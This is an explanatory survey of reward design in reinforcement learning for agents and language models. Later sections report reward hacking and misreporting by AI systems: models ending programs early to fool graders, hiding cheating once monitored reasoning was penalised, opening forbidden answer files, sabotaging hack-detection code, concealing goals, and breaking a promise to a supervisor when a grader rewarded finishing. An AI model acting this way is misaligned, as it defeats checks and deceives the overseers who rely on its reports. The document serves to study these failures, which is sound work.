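A small language model begins with far more knowledge than an untrained robot, but it may still rarely give a fully correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of the reward matters for such a model. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The training questions required two to four linked facts. For example, to find out where a film's director was born, the agent first has to find the director's name and then search for that name.

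They used GRPO with groups of five attempts and compared three rewards:

- **Exact match** gives 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word, ignoring details such as capital letters, and 0 otherwise.
- **F1** gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the agent's answer). If the reference is "Paris" and the agent answers "city of Paris", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5.
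- **F1 with a floor** works in the same way but gives 0.1 to an answer that shares no words with the reference, as long as its format is valid.

All other settings stayed the same. Jayadas and colleagues trained the model with each reward on three seeds, nine runs in all, and tested it on seven sets of questions, six of which it had not trained on. The runs had different lengths, so the main comparison takes the best version of each model from its first 180 training steps. The table gives the share of exact matches, averaged over the seven sets:

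| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean to step 180 | Mean over full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.315 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.294 |

The model scored 0.092 before training, so it learned a great deal even when rewarded only for exact matches. But exact match was the worst of the three rewards on every seed, although the test measured exact matches. If the form of the reward made no difference, exact match would come last on all three seeds with a probability of (1/3)³, or about 3.7 per cent. The probability that some reward, not necessarily exact match, would come last on all three is about 11 per cent, which is a fairer figure if we had no reason to single out exact match in advance.

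#### Why partial credit may have helped

Early in training, fewer than 5 per cent of attempts were exact matches. If all questions were equally hard, almost four groups in five would contain no success for GRPO to learn from, but F1 would still score close answers above useless ones. Jayadas and colleagues propose this explanation, but they did not record how much rewards varied within groups. On every seed, the updates were smallest with exact match, which is consistent with a weak learning signal.

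On questions that needed several searches, agents trained on exact match failed to finish 22.8 per cent of their attempts, compared with 12.7 per cent for F1 and 5.0 per cent for F1 with a floor. When they finished after two searches, their answers were slightly better than those of the other agents. An exact-match reward gives zero both to a wrong answer and to an attempt that runs out of space, so it encourages an agent to finish only if the answer is right. F1 gives partial credit, so it also encourages an agent to finish with a partly right answer.

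Partial credit also led the agents to use fewer tool calls and less text, although none of the rewards included a term for brevity. In the longest run with F1, the average number of searches and other tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question, and the amount of text fell by more than 40 per cent. With exact match, both ended close to where they had started.

#### How far to trust the result

Jayadas and colleagues trained one small model on one set of questions, using only three seeds. For each run, they chose the best of roughly 18 to 31 versions of the model by its score on the test questions. This raises every score, perhaps by different amounts. They think only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and exact match on seed 44 is clearly larger than this effect.

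That same seed provides the best reason to doubt the conclusion. The exact-match run continued to step 310 and recovered from 0.249 to 0.318, above the 0.309 reached by F1 with a floor. Training with sparse rewards may start slowly. Larger groups could also have helped, since they are more likely to contain an exact match.

An earlier experiment found the opposite order. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using PPO instead of GRPO. The larger model averaged 0.422 when trained with exact match as the reward and 0.391 when trained with F1. During F1 training, it increasingly gave no answer, because a missing answer and a wrong one both earned zero.

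Xu and colleagues then subtracted 0.1 from the F1 reward if the agent had not searched and another 0.1 if it had not answered. The average rose to 0.429, slightly above the average with exact match. The smaller model scored 0.297 with exact match, 0.288 with F1 and 0.321 with F1 and the penalties. The results favour partial credit only when the reward also keeps the agent from giving up. Verma reports a similar pattern with a search agent, which collapsed when trained on F1 alone but not when trained on a reward made of several parts.

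Model size does not fully explain the disagreement. Jayadas and colleagues point to another experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model in which F1 did better than exact match, and their own small model did not stop answering even without the floor. Nobody has yet shown what makes an agent stop answering. The experiments also used different algorithms and training questions, so a developer cannot safely reuse a reward from another project without testing it.

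### Rewards for each step

F1 is denser than exact match, but it is still an outcome reward because it scores only the final answer. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. In principle, this difference matters most for long tasks, because an outcome reward treats the good and bad steps of an attempt alike.

For some tasks a program can check each step, as in a formal proof. Otherwise developers can pay people to label steps and train a network to imitate their judgements, or they can estimate the value of a step by trying to continue from it:

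1. Stop the attempt after each step and let the model complete it several times.
2. Count how many of these continuations reach the right answer.
3. Reward each step by how much it raised or lowered that share.

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem. Its first step raises the chance to 60 per cent, its second lowers it to 10 per cent, and its last ends in a wrong answer. If each step's reward is the change in that chance, the rewards are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1, so the second step gets the largest penalty. The rewards add up to −0.3, which is the outcome (0) minus the chance at the start (0.3). With a correct answer, the last reward would be +0.9 and the total +0.7, which is the outcome (1) minus 0.3.

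This is potential-based shaping with the chance of success as the potential. The steps in between cannot change the total, so an agent cannot earn more by adding steps that merely look good. It can do so under a process reward that gives points for every good-looking step.

However, the model has to generate a lot of text to make these estimates. Eight continuations after each of the first 19 steps of a 20-step solution add up to as much text as 76 complete solutions. A trained network avoids this extra generation, but its mistakes become part of the reward.

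#### The evidence for and against

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each reasoning step in school mathematics. Outcome feedback led to about as many correct answers as process feedback and required less labelling. But models sometimes reached correct answers through faulty reasoning, and reducing this required feedback on the steps or a learned reward that imitated it. Their best system used faulty reasoning in 3.4 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 14.0 per cent for the best earlier system.

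*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known result in favour of process feedback. One network was trained on human labels for about 800,000 solution steps, and another on outcomes. Given 1,860 attempts at each of a set of difficult problems, the first picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems and the second for 72.4 per cent. This shows that step labels help in judging finished solutions, which is easier than serving as a reward in training.

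*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) trained models with process rewards, rewarding each step by how much it changed the chance of success, as estimated with a separate model. It reported that RL needed a fifth to a sixth as much experience as with outcome rewards and produced models that were more than 6 per cent more accurate. The models were fairly small and were trained on mathematics.

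But R1-Zero, a much larger model, learned to reason without process rewards, which DeepSeek had tried and abandoned. Process rewards therefore seem unnecessary for problems that a strong model already solves fairly often. They are easier to justify when successes are rare or the reasoning itself matters, provided the scores are hard to exploit.

Search agents can be rewarded for individual steps without human labels for those steps, because the designer knows the right answer to each training question. Jayadas and colleagues mention several recent methods that reward each search according to whether it was needed or how much information it added. For example, if the passages from a search raise the model's estimated probability of the right answer from 10 to 40 per cent, that search could receive a reward of 0.3. The two small penalties that Xu and colleagues added are also a simple process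 reward, and they were enough to stop the agent from giving up.

### What predicts the need for shaping

An agent's initial success rate seems to matter most. R1-Zero began at 15.6 per cent on its mathematics test and SimpleVLA-RL at 17.3 per cent on its long tasks, and both improved greatly with outcome rewards. When SimpleVLA-RL started at zero, it did not learn. The small search agent began at under 5 per cent and did better with partial credit, at least for the first 180 steps. These systems differ in many other ways, so the figures do not establish a threshold. Partial credit can also do harm, as it did with the agents that Xu and colleagues trained.

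Longer tasks usually lower that chance. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time opens the 20-choice lock about once in eight attempts, but would complete a 100-step task only about once in 38,000. Dota is an exception because of self-play, but each result still followed thousands of actions, so the agent needed many more games to work out which actions had mattered.

How long a designer can wait for a success depends on the time and money each trial takes. If an untrained robot succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt takes a minute, a physical robot will take almost 17 hours on average to succeed for the first time. A simulator with 4,096 copies of the robot would produce about four successes in the first minute of simulated time. Budgets also affected the result for the small search agent. A full run cost $120 to $140 in rented computing, and Jayadas and colleagues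 stopped several runs that were still improving. With more training, exact match might have caught up on the other seeds too.

These factors explain when an agent needs hints to find a solution, but some reward terms are meant to control how the agent carries it out. Huang, Ren and colleagues found that unless they limited their humanoid's actions and encouraged smoothness, it tended to stand up with violent, jerky movements that a physical robot could not safely copy. A robot with a better starting policy would still need these limits, because it would earn the same reward for standing up whether it rose gently or threw itself upright.

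## What imperfect rewards teach by mistake

A robot that stands up by throwing itself upright has still done the task. Critics of hand-designed rewards worry more about agents that earn a high score without doing it, and some would rather reward only the outcome. This proposal assumes that the added rewards cause the problem and that checking only the result avoids it.

The best-known example is a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, players are meant to finish a course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent's average score was about 20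 per cent higher than human players'.

OpenAI added no shaping rewards for this agent. It used the game's own score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. But like the bonus that led a bicycle to circle, the targets rewarded steps along the route, and the agent never lost those points. Rewarding only the final position would have closed this loophole, though an untrained agent might rarely have finished.

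### When one reward can safely replace another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can train on a substitute reward, or proxy, without this risk. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the agent's expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward.

For example, a cleaning robot might divide its time between the kitchen, the bedroom and standing idle. The table gives its hourly reward:

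| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the kitchen | 3 | 3 |
| Always clean the bedroom | 2 | 1 |
| Always stand idle | 0 | 0 |
| Half kitchen, half idle | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy ranks the three simple policies correctly but, unlike the true reward, it ranks the half-idle policy above cleaning the bedroom. The proxy is therefore hackable once the robot can mix its activities.

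Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable. If the agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in those frequencies raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and an agent that can choose any policy can make that change. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Other unhackable proxies exist when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies.

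The theorem applies to outcome checks as well as shaped rewards. For example, a set of unit tests that passes even one wrong program is only a proxy for correctness. But the definition is strict, since a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies. In the cleaning example, always cleaning the kitchen is best under both rewards, so training on the proxy could still produce the right robot. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't establish how often agents exploit imperfect rewards in practice.

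In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed rewards in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic, blood-sugar treatment and an Atari game. They varied the agents' abilities, for instance with larger networks, longer training or less noisy observations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

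In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The aim was to keep the average journey time short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge the traffic, but a larger one learned to block the ramp, which kept the motorway fast and left the waiting cars stuck. For example, if ten cars merge and drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If one car stops on the ramp and blocks it while the other nine drive at 25, the average is 22.5, although the stopped car never arrives.

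In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly when the agent passed a certain level of ability. Designers who had tested their reward only on weaker agents would have had no warning. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to reuse a tested reward as agents become more general, because each improvement in the agent could expose a flaw that earlier tests missed.

### Rewarding good habits only when the answer is right

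Verma trained a search agent with 4 billion parameters that shows how hand-designed reward terms can mislead a language model. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The first scored the answer by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The second rewarded "grounding", meaning that the answer's words appeared in the passages the agent had retrieved. The other three penalized excessive tool use, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

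At training step 500, the agent's answers matched exactly on about 26.8 per cent of the test questions. By step 1,000 the training score had climbed to about 0.50, and the agent looked excellent by other measures, with a grounding score of 88 per cent and only about one search per question. But exact matches had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed around step 1,302 as answers ran past the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

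The cause was that the agent earned points for good habits even when its answer was wrong. Verma's repair multiplies the four extra terms by a gate that depends on the answer:

reward = F1 + g × (extra terms), where g = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

The gate g is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Because g rises gradually, a nearly correct answer still receives a small reward for good habits.

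To see the effect, compare two policies whose answers are either perfect or worthless. One is right 27 per cent of the time and earns 0.1 from the extra terms, while the other is right 20 per cent of the time but has better habits, worth 0.4:

| Policy | Plain sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 27% right, extra terms worth 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 20% right, extra terms worth 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

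The less accurate policy scores higher under the plain sum but lower under the gate. Verma writes that the gate removes the loophole. This is true for completely wrong answers, but the gate does not remove every incentive to sacrifice accuracy. If the better habits were worth 0.8, the less accurate policy would earn 0.32 even with the gate and again score higher, so the designer still has to keep the extra terms small.

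The gate also works only if the agent gets some answers right. On a task where nearly every attempt fails, the gate stays shut, so the agent learns nothing from the extra terms when it most needs hints.

Verma reports that the hacking stopped once the gate was added. In a later comparison, an agent trained without the gate did not collapse, but its results declined. Removing all the hand-designed terms was worse, since the agent trained on F1 alone made many useless searches before it collapsed. The exact accuracy figures deserve some caution because two later tests of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, a difference as large as the fall that revealed the hacking.

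Other researchers have also made bonuses depend on success. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) rewards a robot for varied movements, but only in successful attempts, and argues that this leaves the best policies unchanged. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) gives language models a bonus for solving optimisation problems by less common methods. To earn it, the solution must be correct and the code must use the method the model names. Without the second condition, a model could collect the bonus by relabelling its usual method.

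### Loopholes in outcome checks

A reward that depends only on the outcome has no extra terms to exploit, but an agent can still exploit the way the outcome is checked. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to end a program early with a code that means success, which the grader accepted without running all the tests. When they penalized the model for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning them.

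The problem also affected released models. The evaluator METR (2025) reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in less than 1 per cent of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. One possible reason is that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set, which made it easier to exploit.

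Work from 2026 shows that outcome rewards can teach such behaviour to models that start without it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games with deliberate loopholes, such as one that let a model influence its own evaluation, and the models often learned to use them. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, the journalist Harry Booth describes an experiment in which researchers at the company Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and told them not to open a file containing the answers. After ordinary training that rewarded only success, the models opened the file almost every time. Goodfire's remedy is a penalty based on signals inside the network that indicate cheating, but the company has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

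A model can learn the wrong behaviour even when its answers are checked perfectly. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. With four options, a model that cannot do the sum is right 25 per cent of the time if it guesses and at least 50 per cent if it follows such hints. The reward measured exactly what the designers wanted, so this is not reward hacking. The shortcut came from the training questions, and no change to the scoring of answers would have removed it.

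Developers can make cheating much rarer. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan with 25 scenarios that tempt an agent to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1 per cent, while models from several other companies had rates above 10 per cent. Low rates still add up for an agent that works all day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, and one with a rate of 4.1 per cent would almost certainly do so.

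### How far learned cheating spreads

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests can become misaligned in other ways, a more serious problem than being an unreliable programmer. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on tests, then trained it with RL on real programming environments where those methods worked.

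Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about hiding its goals. After safety training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

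One of the most effective remedies was "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of attempts, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. What the model learned therefore depended partly on whether it had to break the rules to earn the reward. The experiment shows how learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour. Because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable environments, it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training.

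A later Anthropic experiment found narrower effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated often on other graded tasks. On tests of conduct that involved no hacking or grading, it did no worse than the normal version and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would misbehave in such ways if the prompt mentioned grading and the environment contained a visible grader.

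### Agents that aim at the grader

These results suggest that some models learn to treat the grader's approval as a goal, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a short account of a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model can hack out of habit, such as by always skipping difficult tests, without considering how anyone will score it. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about the grader, so it may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

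This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since an honest model and a reward-seeking one act alike whenever the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell them apart by changing what the model believes:

1. They generate a large set of realistic documents, such as news articles and papers, which state that the grader rewards one behaviour and that users or the developer want the opposite.
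2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

Suppose one copy of a model writes code in a certain style 80 per cent of the time when documents have led it to believe the grader wants that style, and another copy does so 30 per cent of the time when documents have led it to believe the user wants it. The gap in the grader's favour is 50 points. If the documents only made the style more familiar, both copies would use it equally often and the gap would be zero. Højmark and colleagues prefer this method to stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test.

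They applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of an RL run without safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

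| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so the difference between the two gaps is too large to be due to chance. The method also gave sensible results on models whose aims were known. For a model that another group had trained to cheat, the gap on one programming habit was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But the growth during o3's training was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and the versions tested had not received the safety training that a released model gets.

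In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. Such training therefore does not automatically produce reward-seeking. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether the amount of RL, the tasks or the starting model explains the different results.

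### Can a variety of tasks replace careful rewards?

Supporters of richer environments hope that variety will make the flaws in any single reward unimportant, and their argument works for tricks that are specific to one task. Circling in a lagoon earns points in one boat race and nothing in most other games, so an agent that trains on thousands of games should learn to play them rather than rely on that trick. But the argument does not cover the habit of finding out what the grader checks and satisfying it, because that habit can earn reward in every environment.

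Soubki and colleagues give a formula for how a trait spreads during training. Let s be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for any other, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if training tends to favour answers with the trait. Suppose half of a model's answers show it, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the rest by 0.9. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so the share rises from 50 to 55 per cent. Nothing in the formula requires the reward to mention the trait.

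The variety of training environments matters because updates in one environment can strengthen a trait in others. If a developer divides 10,000 updates evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it gets about 10. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 in either case.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this kind of analysis into a general framework and tests it on several RL pipelines. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, similarly predicts that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if the model rarely thinks about reward at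 first. The toy model assumes that reward-seeking earns more reward on average than ordinary skill and carries over between environments at least as well.

Those assumptions are open to challenge. Careful reasoning and checking one's work also help in almost every environment, so training on varied environments should strengthen them too. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where thinking about the grader earns more reward than doing the task well. Better checks reduce that advantage, but developers then have to work on reward design again. If 1 per cent of checks have a serious loophole, a developer with 10,000 environments has about 100 that reward cheating, and they may all strengthen the same habit.

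The starting model may matter as well. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" effects, in which RL strengthens whatever tendencies a model already has, so training a model in honest habits before RL could make RL more likely to strengthen them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that models will come to care mainly about doing well in training. It predicts that inoculation prompting will help, because a well-meaning model can then earn as much reward as one that cares only about its score.

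Training in varied situations can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. The models did better than a comparable baseline on most of the more than 50 benchmarks. The researchers chose rewards for good conduct and then varied the situations, so variety added to careful reward design rather than replacing it.

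Højmark and colleagues doubt that broader training alone is enough, because a competent reward-seeker could earn as much reward as an honest model in every new situation with a grader. A reward-seeking model may also score well on benchmarks of good conduct. Applying the contrastive test to models trained on good conduct would show whether they still behave honestly when they believe the grader rewards something else.

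## Whether trained skill carries over, and where the engineering went

Having to build rewards and environments limits a general agent only if skill from the training tasks fails to carry over to others. The evidence on whether it does depends on how different the new task is, from a new level of the same game, to a new game in the same simulated world, to a different field altogether.

### Agents that memorised their levels

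For years researchers tested RL agents on the same games the agents had trained on, so an agent that had memorised a series of moves could look as good as one that had learned to play. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game, CoinRun, to tell the two apart. A character runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin, which brings the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on a fixed set and test them on new levels from the same generator.

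They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps, using either a small network or a deeper one. The table gives average scores over five seeds, where 100 means completing every level:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
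| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels almost never failed on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. With 4,000 levels, the deeper network nearly closed this gap, while the small network still had a gap of 12 points. The number of levels an agent needs depends on both its network and what the game requires. In a maze game that required memory, the deeper network needed about 64,000 mazes before its scores on old and new mazes came within a point of each other.

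Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to 16 games, known as Procgen, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of the games, adding training levels eventually raised scores even on those levels. The researchers think a large set works as a curriculum, because skills from easy levels help with hard ones.

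The researchers also trained agents on one fixed series of levels, similar to an Atari game. The agents became competent at the early levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game. High scores on a fixed game are therefore poor evidence of general skill.

Training on varied levels removed much of the memorising without a new reward. But each agent still played only one game, and people had to write 16 level generators.

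### Millions of games in one world

DeepMind's XLand project generated the games as well as the levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated 3D world with ramps, floors and movable objects. A task combines a layout, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. Goals are built from simple relations, such as near, on, seeing and holding, using "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen.

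The agent is given its goal and receives a reward of 1 on every step when the goal holds, and 0 otherwise. One short program can therefore compute the reward for any goal written in the designers' language, so nobody has to write a separate reward for capture the flag or king of the hill.

After training on 700,000 games, the final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve. This is a low bar, since one rewarded step out of 900 was enough. A comparison on some hand-designed tasks is more informative. The table gives the average reward as a share of the 900 steps, an upper limit that even a perfect player could not quite reach:

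| Agent | Share of the upper limit |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task for 100 million steps | 9% |
| XLand agent, with no practice on the task | 39% |
| XLand agent after 100 million steps of practice on the task | 77% |

The extra practice took about 30 minutes. Training from scratch for the same time failed completely on most of the tasks, so the general training was a useful starting point even for tasks the agent could not yet do well.

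The agent's failures reflect what the generator left out of its training worlds. None of those worlds had a place that a player could not leave, and when a test world had a chasm, the agent fell in and stayed there. Every training world also provided a way up to higher floors. In a test world without one, the agent once built a makeshift ramp, but it failed when it needed several. It also failed at first to lead a player who was following it to a particular floor, but it learned to do this with 30 minutes of practice.

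These abilities depended on how the training tasks were selected as well as on their variety. Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything, so a program ran each task ten times with the current agent and ten times with random actions. It kept the task only if the agent usually did better than random play but had not yet mastered it. Without this filter, scores on the agent's weaker tasks fell by about 65 per cent. When the researchers also removed an early training stage that rewarded the agent for achieving a goal and then undoing it, a new agent learned nothing useful.

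DeepMind's successor agent, AdA, had to learn new rules during the test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added rules to XLand, such as one that replaces two objects with a new one when they come close together. Some rules were hidden, so the agent had to experiment. During training, it had up to six tries at each task and kept its memory between them. Its weights stayed fixed in the test, so any improvement between tries came from its memory.

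AdA improved with further tries on more than 80 per cent of the test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. DeepMind used no shaping rewards. A pool of 25 billion training tasks produced a better agent than a pool of 200 million.

The task generator again limited what AdA could do. AdA failed a task that people could solve, in which one object serves as a tool for moving another, because such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The XLand and AdA results are good evidence that simple rewards can produce skill across a vast family of tasks, but neither agent had to act outside a world with the same controls and the same few kinds of object.

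### Does practice at mathematics help with anything else?

Language models can attempt tasks in almost any field, so researchers can train one in a single field and test it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base using GRPO on mathematics problems alone. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.0 to 55.7 per cent. Its scores also rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent in programming and from 42.6 to 57.7 per cent on graduate-level science questions, while its ability to follow instructions stayed about the same.

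A second copy learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. It became nearly as good at mathematics, but its score for following instructions dropped from 69.2 to 42.3 per cent. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 published models and concluded that RL disturbs a model's other abilities much less than imitation does.

A later experiment with the same starting model and problems from the same collection had less encouraging results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model from Google, and tested both models in four areas. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

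| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after maths RL | Gemma before | Gemma after maths RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
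| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Mathematics training made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, but made Gemma worse at planning and better at using tools. Qwen's score for following instructions fell by 6.6 points, whereas in the earlier experiment it had risen by 0.8. The two groups used different training and scoring methods, which may explain the conflict. Still, a developer could not have predicted either experiment's result from the other.

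#### Why the same training helps one task and hurts another

Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL changes which strategies a model prefers. They compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the starting model's 16 answers to that question, although it might have appeared in a larger sample.

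They then analysed a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. After long training, it keeps only the strategies that worked best on similar training problems, in their original proportions. Its chance of picking a strategy that works on a new task is then

P(kept and works) / P(kept)

where both probabilities come from the model before training. Suppose a model would approach a new puzzle with algebra half the time, with trial and error 30 per cent of the time and with a diagram 20 per cent of the time. Training keeps algebra and trial and error. If only trial and error solves the puzzle, the chance of picking it rises from 30 to 0.3/0.8 = 37.5 per cent. If only a diagram would work, the chance falls from 20 per cent to zero.

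The real model is more complicated, but this account explains how one training run can cause both gains and losses. It also shows why a broad mixture of problems should help, since training would then preserve more strategies. Training in one field can also widen the range of problems a model solves in another. On a puzzle set called BoxNet, mathematics training raised the share of problems that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent.

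#### Negative results

In the largest negative study, *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 published models with the models they had started from on 16 benchmarks. RL raised accuracy by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points elsewhere. One programming model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it.

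Published models differ in many ways besides their training field, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics and programming improved performance in both, but not reliably in law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy questions also improved performance in mathematics and programming. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it is unclear whether larger models would transfer more.

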